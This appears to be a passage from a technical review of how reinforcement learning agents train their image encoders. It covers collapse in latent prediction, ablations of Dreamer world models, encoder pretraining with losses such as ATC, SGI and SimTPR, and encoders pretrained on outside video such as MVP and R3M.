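### How agents prevent collapse

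The simplest remedy is to stop the gradient at the target, so that the encoder is updated only to improve its prediction, not to make the target easier to predict. In the two-state example, the prediction from A and the average target are both −0.8, so the encoder receives no net update and the feature stays at 1 and −1.

Tang and colleagues proved a more general version for linear features, treating each feature as a vector of its values across all states. If no gradient flows through the target and the predictor is always the best possible one for the current features, the features' lengths and the angles between them stay constant during training. This is because the best linear predictor leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the features, so the update can rotate the features together but cannot shrink them or make them point in the same direction.

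Both conditions matter. When Tang and colleagues trained two features in 100 randomly generated environments, the features started to collapse onto each other if the gradient reached the target or the predictor was noisy. Real agents meet the condition on the predictor only roughly, by making it much smaller than the encoder so that it can learn faster. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps. With realistic steps, the features partly collapsed but still held information about the transitions.

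The guarantee also does not stop an individual feature from becoming useless. If a single feature in the two-state example starts at 1 in A and 0 in B, training moves it to about 0.71 in both. Its length stays the same, but it no longer distinguishes the states. Two features that start at right angles cannot both become constant, so at least one still distinguishes A from B.

Tang and colleagues also showed that when transitions are equally likely in both directions, training moves the features towards the strongest patterns in the transition matrix, measured by the sum of their squared eigenvalues. In the example, the constant feature has an eigenvalue of 1 and the feature that separates A from B has an eigenvalue of −0.8, so their squares are 1 and 0.64. Latent prediction thus favours whatever is most predictable under the current policy. When transitions are not symmetric, training a single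 set of features can make almost no progress, so Tang and colleagues proposed learning a second set that predicts backwards in time.

A momentum target encoder receives no gradient and also lags behind the trained encoder. In SPR, the lag mattered less than the stopped gradient. With augmentation, Schwarzer and colleagues got the best scores by copying the encoder's current weights into the target. Letting the gradient through the target lowered the median score from 41.5% to 27.8%, below the 34.6% of Rainbow with no added loss. The agent still learned something, probably because a constant encoder cannot predict reward, so the RL loss discourages collapse.

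The choice of error measure also matters. When Schwarzer and colleagues replaced cosine similarity with squared error, SPR's median score was 4.0%, only slightly better than random play. This may be because shrinking the features, as in the two-state example, reduces squared error but leaves cosine similarity unchanged.

Decorrelation penalises collapse directly. In *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) added the Barlow Twins loss, also used in BarlowRL, to latent prediction. They treat collapse as a matter of degree. An encoder that outputs 512 numbers, nearly all of them copies of a few underlying ones, has a low feature rank. To measure the rank, they encode 1,000 observations and count the independent directions in which the features vary by more than a negligible amount.

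Lee and colleagues argue that decorrelation losses suit RL better than contrastive losses. A batch often contains consecutive frames that look alike and call for the same action, and a contrastive loss pushes their features apart. A decorrelation loss reduces the correlation between feature dimensions, so similar frames can keep similar values. But Stooke and colleagues found that telling neighbouring frames apart helped in Breakout, so the effect of separating similar frames depends on the game.

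### Training a policy inside a world model

SPR uses its predictions only to train the encoder. A world model also serves as a learned simulator in which the agent can practise. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third version of an agent built this way.

DreamerV3's model state has two parts. A recurrent network summarises the past frames and actions, and the encoder combines this summary with the current image to produce a set of discrete features. The model also predicts those features from the summary alone, before seeing the image. From the full state *s*, separate networks reconstruct the image *o*, predict the reward *r*, and predict whether the episode continues, *c*. If *q* is the encoder's probability distribution over the features and *p* the model's prediction of it, the loss is

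$$L=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[-\ln p(o_t|s_t)-\ln p(r_t|s_t)-\ln p(c_t|s_t)+\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q_t)\,\|\,p_t]\big)+0.1\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q_t\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_t)]\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how badly the prediction fits the encoder's features, and sg stops the gradient. The fourth term improves the prediction. The fifth makes the features easier to predict, which can lead to collapse. DreamerV3 limits this risk by weighting the fifth term by 0.1 and switching off both terms whenever the divergence is below 1 nat. The decoder also helps prevent collapse, since the features must hold enough information to reconstruct the image.

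To train the policy, the program starts from model states computed from stored experience and lets the actor choose actions inside the model for 15 steps. The model supplies the features and rewards, so no images are needed. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), the previous version, DreamerV2, learned its policy from 468 billion imagined states, about 10,000 times the number of real observations.

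### Blocking the image gradient or the reward gradient

A Dreamer encoder learns from both images and reward, so researchers can block either gradient and see how much the agent depends on it. Hafner and colleagues ran this test on DreamerV2 with 55 Atari games, training for 200 million frames per game. The network whose gradient was blocked still learned its own task, but its error no longer changed the encoder's features.

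| Blocked gradient | Mean score, as a fraction of the human record | Median human-normalized score | Games better, worse and tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 164% | Not applicable |
| Reward prediction | 0.24 | 168% | 15, 22 and 18 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.01 | 4% | 3, 51 and 1 |

The first score column caps each game at the human world record so that a few games cannot dominate the average. A tie means a difference of less than 5%. Without the image gradient, the agent learned almost nothing, while blocking the reward gradient made little difference overall. Hafner and colleagues suggest that 15 games improved without the reward gradient because features not tied to past rewards may generalize better to new situations. The uncapped human-normalized mean fell from 1,133% to 618%, but a few games with weak human scores dominate that measure.

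An experiment with DreamerV2 provides some of the best evidence that an encoder needs no gradient from reward. The agent's actor and critic never train the encoder, so blocking the reward predictor's gradient removed the last direct influence of reward on the encoder's features. The resulting agent scored 0.24, compared with 0.17 for Rainbow and 0.21 for IQN, two strong agents that learn end-to-end. Reward still affected which frames the encoder saw, through the policy that collected them. The agents also differ in much more than their encoders, since only DreamerV2 trains its policy in a learned model.

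Reward alone can train an encoder on these games. In the same comparison, Rainbow, whose encoder learns only from reward, scored far above the 0.01 that DreamerV2 scored without image gradients. That near-zero score therefore reflects a weakness of this world model when it has no image loss, and doesn't show that reward is a useless signal. One possible cause is the loss that makes features easier to predict, which can strip them of information when the decoder's gradients no longer train them to retain it.

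In 2023, Hafner and colleagues repeated the test with DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks. This time they blocked the gradients of both reward and value prediction, because DreamerV3 also trains its critic on real experience. They published learning curves rather than final scores, and the curves show that the agent again depended mainly on reconstruction, but that reward and value gradients improved performance further on some tasks. This result gives more reason than the first test did to keep reward as a training signal alongside reconstruction.

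MuZero is the main evidence that world models don't need an image loss. It learns a model by predicting rewards, values and its own choice of actions, and never reconstructs a frame. In the comparison by Hafner and colleagues, MuZero had a median human-normalized score of 693% after 200 million Atari frames, close to DreamerV3's 830%. It was ahead in several games, including Breakout, where it scored 799 to DreamerV3's 384. But MuZero also searches through possible action sequences before each move, and training it on that many frames took about 80 accelerator-days, compared with 10 for DreamerV2.

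Video Pinball shows a drawback of reconstruction. It is the one game in which DreamerV2 did clearly worse than the model-free agents. The ball covers a single pixel, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss provided too little training signal for the encoder to represent it. DreamerV3 also uses a decoder, yet it later scored 940,631 in this game, above MuZero's 775,304.

Minecraft offers a test with rare rewards. The agent gets a point for each of 12 items, ending with a diamond, which experienced players take about 20 minutes to reach. Every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while no PPO, Rainbow or IMPALA agent did. This fits the argument that reward-free losses help most when rewards are scarce. But DreamerV3 also practices in imagination, which could explain the difference, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

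### World models without a decoder

A decoder takes time to train and makes the model use features to represent the background, so several teams have removed it. TD-MPC2 learns by predicting latent states, rewards and values, and plans actions in latent space. DreamerPro, originally built on DreamerV2, replaces the decoder with a loss that matches different augmented views of an image. *MuDreamer* (2024) is another Dreamer variant without reconstruction.

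*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most recent of these comparisons. Its agent keeps the rest of DreamerV3 but replaces the decoder with a Barlow Twins loss. BarlowRL compares two crops of an image, but R2-Dreamer needs no augmentation because it compares two signals the model already has, the image layers' output and a linear projection of the model state. The model state combines that output with the summary of the past. For the two signals to match, the state has to retain what the image layers extracted, so the loss works somewhat like reconstructing features instead of pixels. The gradient stops at the image layers' output when it serves as the target, but the loss still trains those layers through the model state. Rewards and values also train the encoder, as in DreamerV3.

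Morihira and colleagues tested R2-Dreamer on 20 DeepMind Control tasks from pixels and on the 50 robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, with five seeds per task. On average, it was competitive with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2, DreamerPro and the end-to-end agent DrQ-v2. They reported the averages only in plots, so small differences are hard to judge. The time savings are clearer, since a million steps of walker-walk took 4.4 hours with R2-Dreamer, compared with 7.0 with their own version of DreamerV3, 6.6 with the official version and 10.4 with DreamerPro, which they rebuilt on DreamerV3.

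Other experiments changed the loss and kept the rest of the agent fixed. Removing augmentation from DreamerPro reduced its scores almost to those of a Dreamer with no image loss. Adding random-shift augmentation to R2-Dreamer helped only marginally. At least on these tasks, decorrelation seems to play the role in R2-Dreamer that augmentation plays in DreamerPro.

The difference was larger when the relevant objects were tiny. Morihira and colleagues built DMC-Subtle, five DeepMind Control tasks in which, for example, the ball to catch is a twelfth of its normal size and the pole to balance is a twentieth of its normal width. R2-Dreamer scored substantially higher than all the other agents. DreamerV3 uses no augmentation, so its lower scores support the old criticism that pixel error neglects small objects. DrQ-v2 and TD-MPC2 have no decoder but augment their images by shifting them, and adding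 shifts to R2-Dreamer considerably lowered its scores. Both reconstruction and augmentation can therefore make an agent miss small details.

The result still needs confirming on tasks that R2-Dreamer's designers did not choose. Morihira and colleagues have not yet tested it on the humanoid or with moving backgrounds. Its loss retains whatever the image layers extract, which might include distractions from a moving background.

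### What trains the leading agents' encoders

On Atari 100k, agents trained with both reward and a reward-free loss have outscored those trained with reward alone. The Rainbow row below comes from Schwarzer and colleagues, and the other scores come from the comparison by Hafner and colleagues.

| Agent | Signals that train the encoder | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | Reward and value prediction, latent prediction | 190% | 109% |
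| DreamerV3 | Reconstruction, latent prediction, reward and value prediction | 125% | 49% |
| SPR | TD loss, latent prediction | 62% | 40% |
| Rainbow with augmentation | TD loss | 48% | 35% |
| PPO | RL loss | 11% | 2% |

EfficientZero, which adds latent prediction to MuZero's design, has the highest scores in the table, but it was tested under easier conditions. It receives higher-resolution images, restarts levels early to get more varied data, and uses information about lost lives. DreamerV3 scores highest among the agents that followed the standard rules more closely. The table is more useful for comparing designs than for ranking current agents, because newer ones, including EfficientZero V2, have since appeared.

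The pattern is less clear for control from pixels. Hafner and colleagues compared DreamerV3 with DrQ-v2 and CURL on 20 DeepMind Control tasks after a million simulator steps. The mean task score was 786 for DreamerV3, 705 for DrQ-v2 and 525 for CURL. Much of DreamerV3's lead over DrQ-v2 comes from one task, in which a robot finger must turn a hinged body to a small target. DreamerV3 scored 904 on that task and DrQ-v2 scored 247. DrQ-v2 scored higher on finger-spin, 862 to 589.

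DrQ-v2 dates from 2021 and is no longer the strongest end-to-end agent. In 2026, V-Simba, which also trains its encoder by reward alone, matched or beat several agents that use latent prediction, but Morihira and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and R2-Dreamer all combine reward with another loss. No agent therefore has a well-established lead on pixel-based DeepMind Control, and the strongest candidates include one that trains its encoder by reward alone and others that combine reward with another loss.

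## Pretraining on data from the task's own environment

Researchers can also train an encoder with a reward-free loss before RL starts, using recordings from the environment where the agent will later learn. The encoder can learn only about what appears in those recordings. Li and colleagues traced much of the benefit of pretraining on DeepMind Control to the extra data it uses, so the source and amount of the recordings matter as much as the loss.

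### A test for frozen encoders

Stooke and colleagues proposed a benchmark for such encoders, modelled on a common test in computer vision. They collected demonstrations from each environment, trained the encoder on them to convergence, and then trained an RL agent on top of the frozen encoder. They used the same demonstrations for every loss they compared, and the layers above the encoder matched those in their online experiments. The benchmark measures the quality of the final features, regardless of how quickly the encoder learns them.

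Most of the baselines for ATC were losses from earlier agents, such as CURL's contrastive loss. Another baseline, ST-DIM, is a contrastive loss over time that also compares patches from an intermediate layer of the image encoder, which makes the encoder represent the whole screen. A third baseline, an inverse model, predicts the action taken between two observations.

| Benchmark | Losses compared with ATC | Result with frozen encoders |
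|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control, four tasks | CURL's contrast, time-delayed VAE | ATC equal or better on all four, and the only loss to match or beat end-to-end RL on every task |
| DeepMind Lab, two levels | Pixel control, CPC | All similar in the maze, ATC clearly best in laser tag |
| Atari, four games | Pixel control, time-delayed VAE, inverse model, ST-DIM | ATC the only loss to match end-to-end RL in Gravitar and Breakout, and the best loss in Space Invaders |

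The VAE worked better when it reconstructed a later observation instead of its own input, and contrastive learning also benefited from using later observations. The best delay for the VAE was one step on DeepMind Control and three on Atari, and its decoder also received the action.

The Atari result is less clear than the others. Stooke and colleagues write in their text that ATC matched end-to-end RL in two games, but they write in a figure caption that it exceeded end-to-end RL in three of the four. They published learning curves from as few as three runs per game, so the more modest claim is safer. They also ran only a coarse search over each competing method's settings.

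### What the demonstrations cost

Stooke and colleagues took the demonstrations from partly trained RL agents, so the data depended on reward even though ATC's loss did not. On DeepMind Control, they used the first 50,000 transitions of an agent learning the same task. By then, the agents had completely learned the cartpole and ball-in-cup tasks and scored 514 on walker and 630 on cheetah. For Atari, they took 125,000 transitions from the replay buffers of deep Q-networks trained for 15 million steps. The Breakout agent scored 279, and the Pong agent scored 18 out of a possible 21.

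The learning curves start after pretraining, so they leave out the simulator steps used to make the recordings. The DeepMind Control agents repeated each action two to eight times, so 50,000 transitions took 100,000 to 400,000 simulator steps. On Atari, the curves leave out a whole RL run. The benchmark is a fair comparison between reward-free losses because they all had the same data, but it is much weaker evidence that pretraining saves experience compared with end-to-end RL. It also lacks an obvious control, which is to freeze the encoder of the agent that made the recordings and train a new policy on it.

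### One encoder for several tasks

Collecting recordings is less of a burden if many tasks can share an encoder. Stooke and colleagues trained a single ATC encoder on demonstrations from four DeepMind Control tasks, using only 20,000 updates, and froze it. Agents that used it matched or outperformed end-to-end RL on four other tasks.

Three of those tasks involved bodies the encoder had never seen (a hopper, a pendulum and a finger). The fourth was the sparse-reward version of cartpole-swingup, in which the cart and pole were familiar but the reward was new. The shared encoder helped especially with the pendulum and the sparse cartpole, both of which were hard to learn from scratch.

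Sharing an encoder worked much less well across Atari games than across DeepMind Control tasks. When one encoder learned from eight games at once, scores fell in three of them compared with an encoder trained on each game alone. Doubling the number of filters in each image layer recovered part of the loss, so the smaller network had lacked capacity. Stooke and colleagues then trained encoders on seven games and tested them on the eighth. Scores fell in most games but stayed well above those of a frozen encoder with random weights. The difference is probably because DeepMind Control draws all its bodies in a similar style, while each Atari game has its own graphics.

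A frozen random encoder can be an unreliable baseline because its performance can depend on how the screens are preprocessed. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), no agent with such an encoder reached a score of 18 in Pong within 50 million steps on unaltered screens. With centred screens, agents did reach 18, but they needed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many steps as agents with a trained encoder on the same input.

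### Three losses at once

*Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* tests pretraining more thoroughly, across 26 Atari games and several grades of data. It introduces SGI, which adds up three losses and needs observations and actions but no game reward:

- Latent prediction is the SPR loss.
- Inverse dynamics predicts each action from the predicted features before it and the real features after it.
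- Goal-conditioned RL trains a value network to estimate how well each action leads towards a chosen set of features.

The third loss is itself a form of RL, but with an invented reward. The program picks a goal *g* by taking the features of a frame up to 50 steps ahead and mixing in some noise. In a fifth of cases it swaps the goal for one from elsewhere in the batch, so that some goals are hard to reach. The reward is the increase in closeness to the goal over one step:

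$$r_t=c(z_{t+1},g)-c(z_t,g),\qquad c(z,g)=\exp\Big(2\,\frac{z\cdot g}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}-2\Big).$$

Here *z* stands for the target encoder's features. If their cosine similarity to the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.8, closeness rises from 0.37 to 0.67 and the reward is 0.30. (The published formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would reward moving away from the goal and is presumably a slip.)

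After pretraining, the agent plays for 100,000 steps while the RL loss and the SPR loss both train the network. The learning rate for the encoder and the transition model drops to a hundredth of its usual value in this phase. The researchers pretrained one encoder per game for each setting, then ran the RL phase ten times. Their uncertainty ranges therefore leave out variation between pretraining runs.

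### How the quality of the data affects scores

The researchers compared four sets of recordings. A random policy produced the first, and a curiosity-driven agent, which explores without using the game's reward, produced the second. The "weak" set holds the first million steps from each of five deep Q-network runs. The "mixed" set draws on checkpoints from throughout a deep Q-network's training. The table gives human-normalized scores. The interquartile mean, or IQM, is the mean of the middle half of all runs, so a few games with huge scores affect it less than the ordinary mean.

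| Pretraining data | Steps | Median score of the policy that gathered it | Median after RL | Mean after RL | IQM after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not applicable | 34.3% | 56.5% | 24.2% |
| Random | 6 million | 0% | 32.6% | 88.8% | 30.2% |
| Curiosity-driven | 6 million | 3.9% | 45.6% | 83.8% | 36.3% |
| Weak | 5 million | 2.8% | 58.9% | 114.4% | 51.0% |
| Mixed | 3 million | 61.8% | 67.9% | 114.9% | 56.7% |

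Only the random and curiosity-driven datasets were collected without using game reward, and pretraining on them raised the IQM by 6 and 12 points. Pretraining on the two datasets from agents trained on reward raised it by 27 and 32 points. Across games and datasets, fine-tuned agents also scored higher when the pretraining data contained more reward per episode, though with diminishing returns.

Pretraining more than doubled the IQM even on the weak set, which was recorded from policies barely better than random, so expert play was not necessary. These policies took many exploratory actions and still made some progress in most games, which probably exposed the encoder to a variety of relevant scenes.

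The mixed set produced the best scores, but the case that it saves effort is also the weakest. The agents that gathered it had an estimated mean score of 127%, higher than the 115% that SGI reached after fine-tuning, so anyone who made such recordings for pretraining would already have a comparable agent. However, the 127% estimate is an upper bound. The recordings would also still be useful for a new task in the same game, though the experiment did not test this.

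Behavioural cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded actions, was a strong alternative on the mixed data. The cloned policy's median score was 13.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised it to 54.8%, with an IQM of 48.1%. Like SGI, cloning uses no reward in its loss, but it learns directly from the decisions of agents trained on reward, so it depends on their quality even more than SGI does.

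All of these agents saw far more data than the benchmark's name suggests. Six million steps of pretraining amount to about four and a half days of play, compared with less than two hours in the RL phase. The gains therefore don't show that pretraining reduces the total experience an agent needs.

### Encoder size

Pretraining with SGI barely changed the median score of the small three-layer encoder that most Atari agents use. The median was 42.3%, compared with 41.5% for SPR, a roughly equivalent agent without pretraining, although the mean rose from 70.4% to 91.4%. A deeper residual network had a lower median than the small encoder without pretraining, at 34.3%, and a much higher one with pretraining, at 67.9%.

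An encoder with about five times as many parameters as that residual network raised the median to 75.3%, the IQM to 74.5% and the mean to 159.8%. The researchers also doubled its pretraining data to six million steps, so size accounts for only part of the gain. About 28 of the 45 points added to the mean come from Breakout, where the score rose from 43 to 252.

Reward alone may thus fail to train a large encoder well in a short RL run, while millions of recorded transitions can do so. This would also help explain why Stooke and colleagues, who used only small encoders, saw modest gains on Atari.

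### Which losses matter

The researchers pretrained the residual encoder with every combination of the three losses on the mixed data.

| Pretraining losses | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 24.2% |
| Latent prediction | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Goal-conditioned RL | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Inverse dynamics | 41.1% | 43.5% |
| Latent prediction and goal-conditioned RL | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Latent prediction and inverse dynamics | 62.9% | 52.2% |
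| Goal-conditioned RL and inverse dynamics | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| All three | 67.9% | 56.7% |

Latent prediction is useful alongside RL but worked very badly as the only pretraining loss. With no reward to counteract it, the encoder's features began to collapse. Once RL began, the encoder's very low learning rate probably gave it little chance to recover, which would explain why these agents did worse than agents without pretraining. The goal-conditioned loss has the same weakness, because constant features make every invented reward zero.

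The inverse dynamics loss prevents collapse because constant features can't be used to predict which action the agent took. It was the only loss that helped by itself, and every successful combination includes it. The case for using all three losses instead of two is weaker, since the difference in IQM between SGI and either of the successful pairs was not statistically significant.

ATC's contrastive loss also prevented collapse, but with the same encoder and mixed data its IQM was 23.5%, about the same as the 24.2% of the agent without pretraining. Varied features are evidently necessary but not enough. SGI's features were less varied than those of ATC or of inverse dynamics alone, yet they led to higher scores.

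### Decorrelated features

Lee and colleagues judged ATC more favourably in their 2023 comparison. They pretrained a similar residual encoder on 1.5 million frames per game from a partly trained deep Q-network, froze it, and trained a Rainbow policy on top for 100,000 steps without an auxiliary loss. Their decorrelation method, SimTPR, normally uses only observations, but a second version also uses the recorded actions and learns to predict them.

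| Pretraining loss | Recordings used | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16.1% |
| Barlow Twins | Observations | 22.4% |
| CURL's contrast | Observations | 24.7% |
| VAE | Observations | 26.6% |
| Dreamer-style recurrent model | Observations | 30.2% |
| ATC | Observations | 35.3% |
| SimTPR | Observations | 45.1% |
| Inverse dynamics | Observations and actions | 34.3% |
| SGI | Observations and actions | 38.0% |
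| Behavioural cloning | Observations and actions | 41.3% |
| SimTPR with action prediction | Observations and actions | 50.0% |

The three best losses without actions all link frames across time, while the three below them use single moments, which agrees with the results of Stooke and colleagues. SimTPR's lead over SGI is less certain, because SGI was designed for gentle fine-tuning together with the SPR loss, and this test allowed neither.

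Several differences could explain why ATC did better here than in the SGI experiments. Lee and colleagues tried three learning rates for each pretraining loss and chose the encoder whose features best predicted rewards and actions in recordings of expert play. In the SGI experiments, ATC used SGI's optimiser settings. The baselines also differ, because the SGI agents without pretraining used the SPR loss during RL. Without that loss, their IQM was 13.9%, close to the 16.1% that Lee and colleagues report. There is also some doubt about the 16.1%, because one table attributes it to DrQ, an end-to-end agent, while another lists its encoder as frozen.

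Lee and colleagues compared ways to prevent collapse, keeping the rest of their method the same. Plain latent prediction had a feature rank of 156 out of a possible 512 and an IQM of 18.9%. A contrastive loss raised the rank to 443 and the IQM to 33.1%. Decorrelation gave a slightly lower rank, 421, but a much higher IQM of 45.1%. Combining the two losses gave the highest rank, 472, but an IQM of only 34.2%.

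A higher rank doesn't guarantee a better agent. Rank and score had a correlation of 0.54 across the 26 games. Every game with a rank of 300 or less had a low score, but so did some with a high rank. In line with Lee and colleagues' objection to contrastive losses, the similarity between frames dropped much faster with time under a contrastive loss than under a decorrelation loss.

### Freezing or fine-tuning

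On Atari 100k, ordinary fine-tuning of the pretrained encoder did worse than freezing it in both sets of experiments, although fine-tuning should do at least as well because it can correct whatever the pretraining missed. The table gives the interquartile mean (IQM) for each way of using the encoder.

| Treatment during RL | SGI | SimTPR |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 24.2% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.3% | 36.6% |
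| Frozen encoder | 51.0% | 45.1% |
| Modified fine-tuning | 56.7% (learning rate cut a hundredfold) | 60.1% (periodic resets of the policy layers) |

The SGI paper suggests that early RL gradients may destroy useful features. This is plausible because the encoder's gradient passes through a critic that starts out untrained. A low learning rate limits the damage until the critic improves.

Lee and colleagues instead argue that a pretrained agent adapts so quickly that it overfits its first experiences and then struggles to learn from new ones. To counter this, they gave the policy layers new random weights every 40,000 updates while continuing to fine-tune the encoder. Performance improved greatly. If untrained layers on top of the encoder were the main problem, each reset should have hurt performance by reintroducing them, so the improvement points towards overfitting, at least in their agent.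 But they did not report the effect of the same resets on an agent with a frozen encoder or one without pretraining, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on pretraining.

The loss used during RL matters too. Dropping the SPR loss from SGI's fine-tuning lowered the IQM from 56.7% to 44.8%, while adding the other two pretraining losses brought no improvement. Pretraining and an auxiliary loss are therefore complementary. The best SGI agents do not decouple representation learning from RL, because both reward and latent prediction continue to adjust the encoder during fine-tuning.

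Freezing the encoder was safe in these tests partly because the recordings covered enough of each game. SGI's frozen encoder was trained on the mixed set, which included play by capable agents. A frozen encoder trained only on random play cannot adapt to later levels. The SGI experiments did not test freezing an encoder trained on the random set, where freezing would probably do worst.

### Recordings without any reward

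Reward-free exploration can collect more varied data than random actions without training the data-collecting agent on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (2021) studies Proto-RL, an agent that explores DeepMind Control for 500,000 steps before it receives any task reward. It then freezes the representation it has learned and trains on the task for another 500,000 steps. On 16 tasks, it consistently beat other methods that first explore without reward, and in many cases it beat DrQ, which received reward from the start.

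This is stronger evidence for reward-free features than a benchmark built on demonstrations, because neither the loss nor the data depends on the task's reward. A single task still takes a million steps, and the first half is exploration without reward, though several tasks with the same body could share that half. On three tasks, 200,000 steps of exploration were enough to learn useful features.

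On Atari, pretraining methods have used very different amounts of exploration. The SGI experiments list a median of 47.5% after fine-tuning for APT, an agent that explores for 250 million steps. SGI reached 45.6% with six million steps recorded during curiosity-driven exploration. This suggests that a good loss can compensate for much less exploration.

Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, extended latent prediction to the long-term behaviour of many policies. In the simplest form of their loss, *z* labels a policy, *a*′ is the action that this policy would take next, and *T* predicts the discounted sum of the features it would encounter:

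$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert T(f_\xi(o_t),a_t,z)-\bar f_\xi(o_{t+1})-\gamma\,\bar T(\bar f_\xi(o_{t+1}),a',z)\rVert^2\big].$$

The bars again mark the target copies. This loss is the TD loss with the next features in place of the reward, so it trains the encoder to support value estimates for many possible rewards. The full method uses two encoders that predict each other's features, and it adds a penalty that discourages collapse.

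After pretraining on reward-free recordings, TD-JEPA can choose a policy for a new reward without further RL. It fits the reward as a weighted sum of features, using only some observations labelled with that reward. Across DeepMind Control tasks with four kinds of body, it averaged 629 from pixels and 661 from the true state. The gap is small, but the test left out the humanoid and dog, on which pixel-based agents struggle most.

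Bagatella and colleagues also trained the agent further with RL on pixel-based tasks. Pretrained agents learned much faster than agents trained from scratch, and a frozen encoder was often good enough. This supports freezing the encoder outside Atari, but it doesn't isolate the encoder's contribution, since the agents also started with a pretrained policy and critic.

### Robot demonstrations in 2026

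Hung, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a common situation in robotics, where a small set of successful demonstrations of the target task is available before RL starts. They pretrained encoders on these demonstrations and then ran the same RL algorithm from each starting point, with three runs per task. They used 3 tasks from Robomimic and 15 from RLBench, another set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

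One of their reward-free losses was contrastive and trained the encoder to give similar representations to frames close in time, much as ATC does. With EXPO, an algorithm that reuses stored experience, this pretraining gave little or no gain over random initial weights. With PPO on the Robomimic tasks, it raised the average success rate from 86.4% to 89.6%. Most of that gain came from fitting a square nut onto a peg, where success rose from 64.2% to 75.4%, but the standard error of the 64.2% figure was 16.5 points.

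The agents' access to data may explain part of the difference from Atari. EXPO's replay buffer starts with the demonstrations, so an agent with random initial weights learns from the same recordings as a pretrained one. In the SGI experiments, the agent without pretraining never saw the millions of recorded steps. The robot agents also receive the arm's joint readings, so they need less information from the encoder.

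The time-contrastive features also mainly separated one demonstration from another, instead of grouping the same stage of the task across demonstrations. A linear probe on these features explained 60% of the variance in the object's angle relative to the gripper, compared with 45% for an untrained encoder. An encoder that Hung and colleagues pretrained with reward reached 81% and gave the highest average success rate with both RL algorithms.

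## Encoders pretrained on photographs and outside video

A pretrained visual representation is an encoder trained, usually without reward, on photographs and videos from outside the agent's environment. These already exist in large numbers, while recordings from the agent's own environment take time to collect and each new environment needs new ones. Researchers can download a pretrained encoder and use it for almost any task that involves a camera, but its training images may look nothing like the images from their simulator or robot.

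### How the encoders learn

Xiao, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control*, trained an encoder called MVP on about 700,000 video frames, mostly of people handling objects. They cut each 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 square patches and hid about three quarters of them. Using a reconstruction loss, they trained the encoder and a decoder to predict the hidden pixels from the remaining 49 or so patches. The encoder is a vision transformer, which processes all the patches it receives together. After pretraining, they discarded the decoder and gave the encoder whole images.

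Majumdar, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex*, trained VC-1, a larger transformer, with the same masked loss. Its 5.6 million training images come from over 4,000 hours of first-person video and from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

R3M relies on contrast over time instead. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, trained it on Ego4D, over 3,500 hours of video of people cooking, socializing and doing other everyday things. For each update, the program takes three frames *i*, *j* and *k* from one clip, in that order, and one frame from a different clip. With *z* for the features, *z*′ for those of the frame from the other clip, and *d* for the distance between two sets of features, the loss is

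$$L_{\text{time}}=-\ln\frac{e^{-d(z_i,z_j)}}{e^{-d(z_i,z_j)}+e^{-d(z_i,z_k)}+e^{-d(z_i,z')}}.$$

If the three distances are 1, 2 and 3, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. The loss falls as frame *j* gets closer to frame *i* relative to the other two frames. Frame *k* shows the same scene as frame *i*, so the encoder has to represent what changed as well as recognise the scene. Nair and colleagues added a penalty that keeps most features near zero and a loss for matching the video to a written description of the activity. R3M therefore uses human annotation, though no reward.

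Two general vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, also appear often in control experiments. CLIP learned to match 400 million images from the web with their captions. DINOv2 learned from 142 million photographs without captions or labels. Its loss is a successor to the DINO loss, which Li and colleagues tested as an auxiliary loss.

Researchers usually freeze these encoders and train a small policy network on their output, often together with the robot's joint readings.

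### Strong results in imitation learning

Much of the early enthusiasm came from results in behavioural cloning. *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control* (Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) compared frozen encoders in four simulators: Habitat (navigation through realistic rooms), DeepMind Control, Adroit (a human-like hand) and a kitchen with a robot arm. Every pretrained encoder beat both a frozen untrained one and a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

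The best encoder in "The Unsurprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control" was trained on ImageNet with MoCo, a contrastive loss that matches two altered copies of a photograph. The last layer's features worked best for navigation, which requires recognising walls and obstacles. Features from earlier layers keep more spatial detail and worked better for controlling bodies and hands. Policies using an encoder that combined three layers, usually called PVR, were competitive with policies given the true state in all four simulators.

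Parisi and colleagues had only 25 to 100 demonstrations per task outside Habitat, and they used no image augmentation for the network trained from scratch. Both conditions favour pretraining. They did not use RL because it needs so much data that comparing many encoders would have been impractical. Nair and colleagues also used behavioural cloning to test R3M, with the encoder frozen. Over 12 simulated robot tasks, R3M raised success by more than 20% compared with training from scratch.

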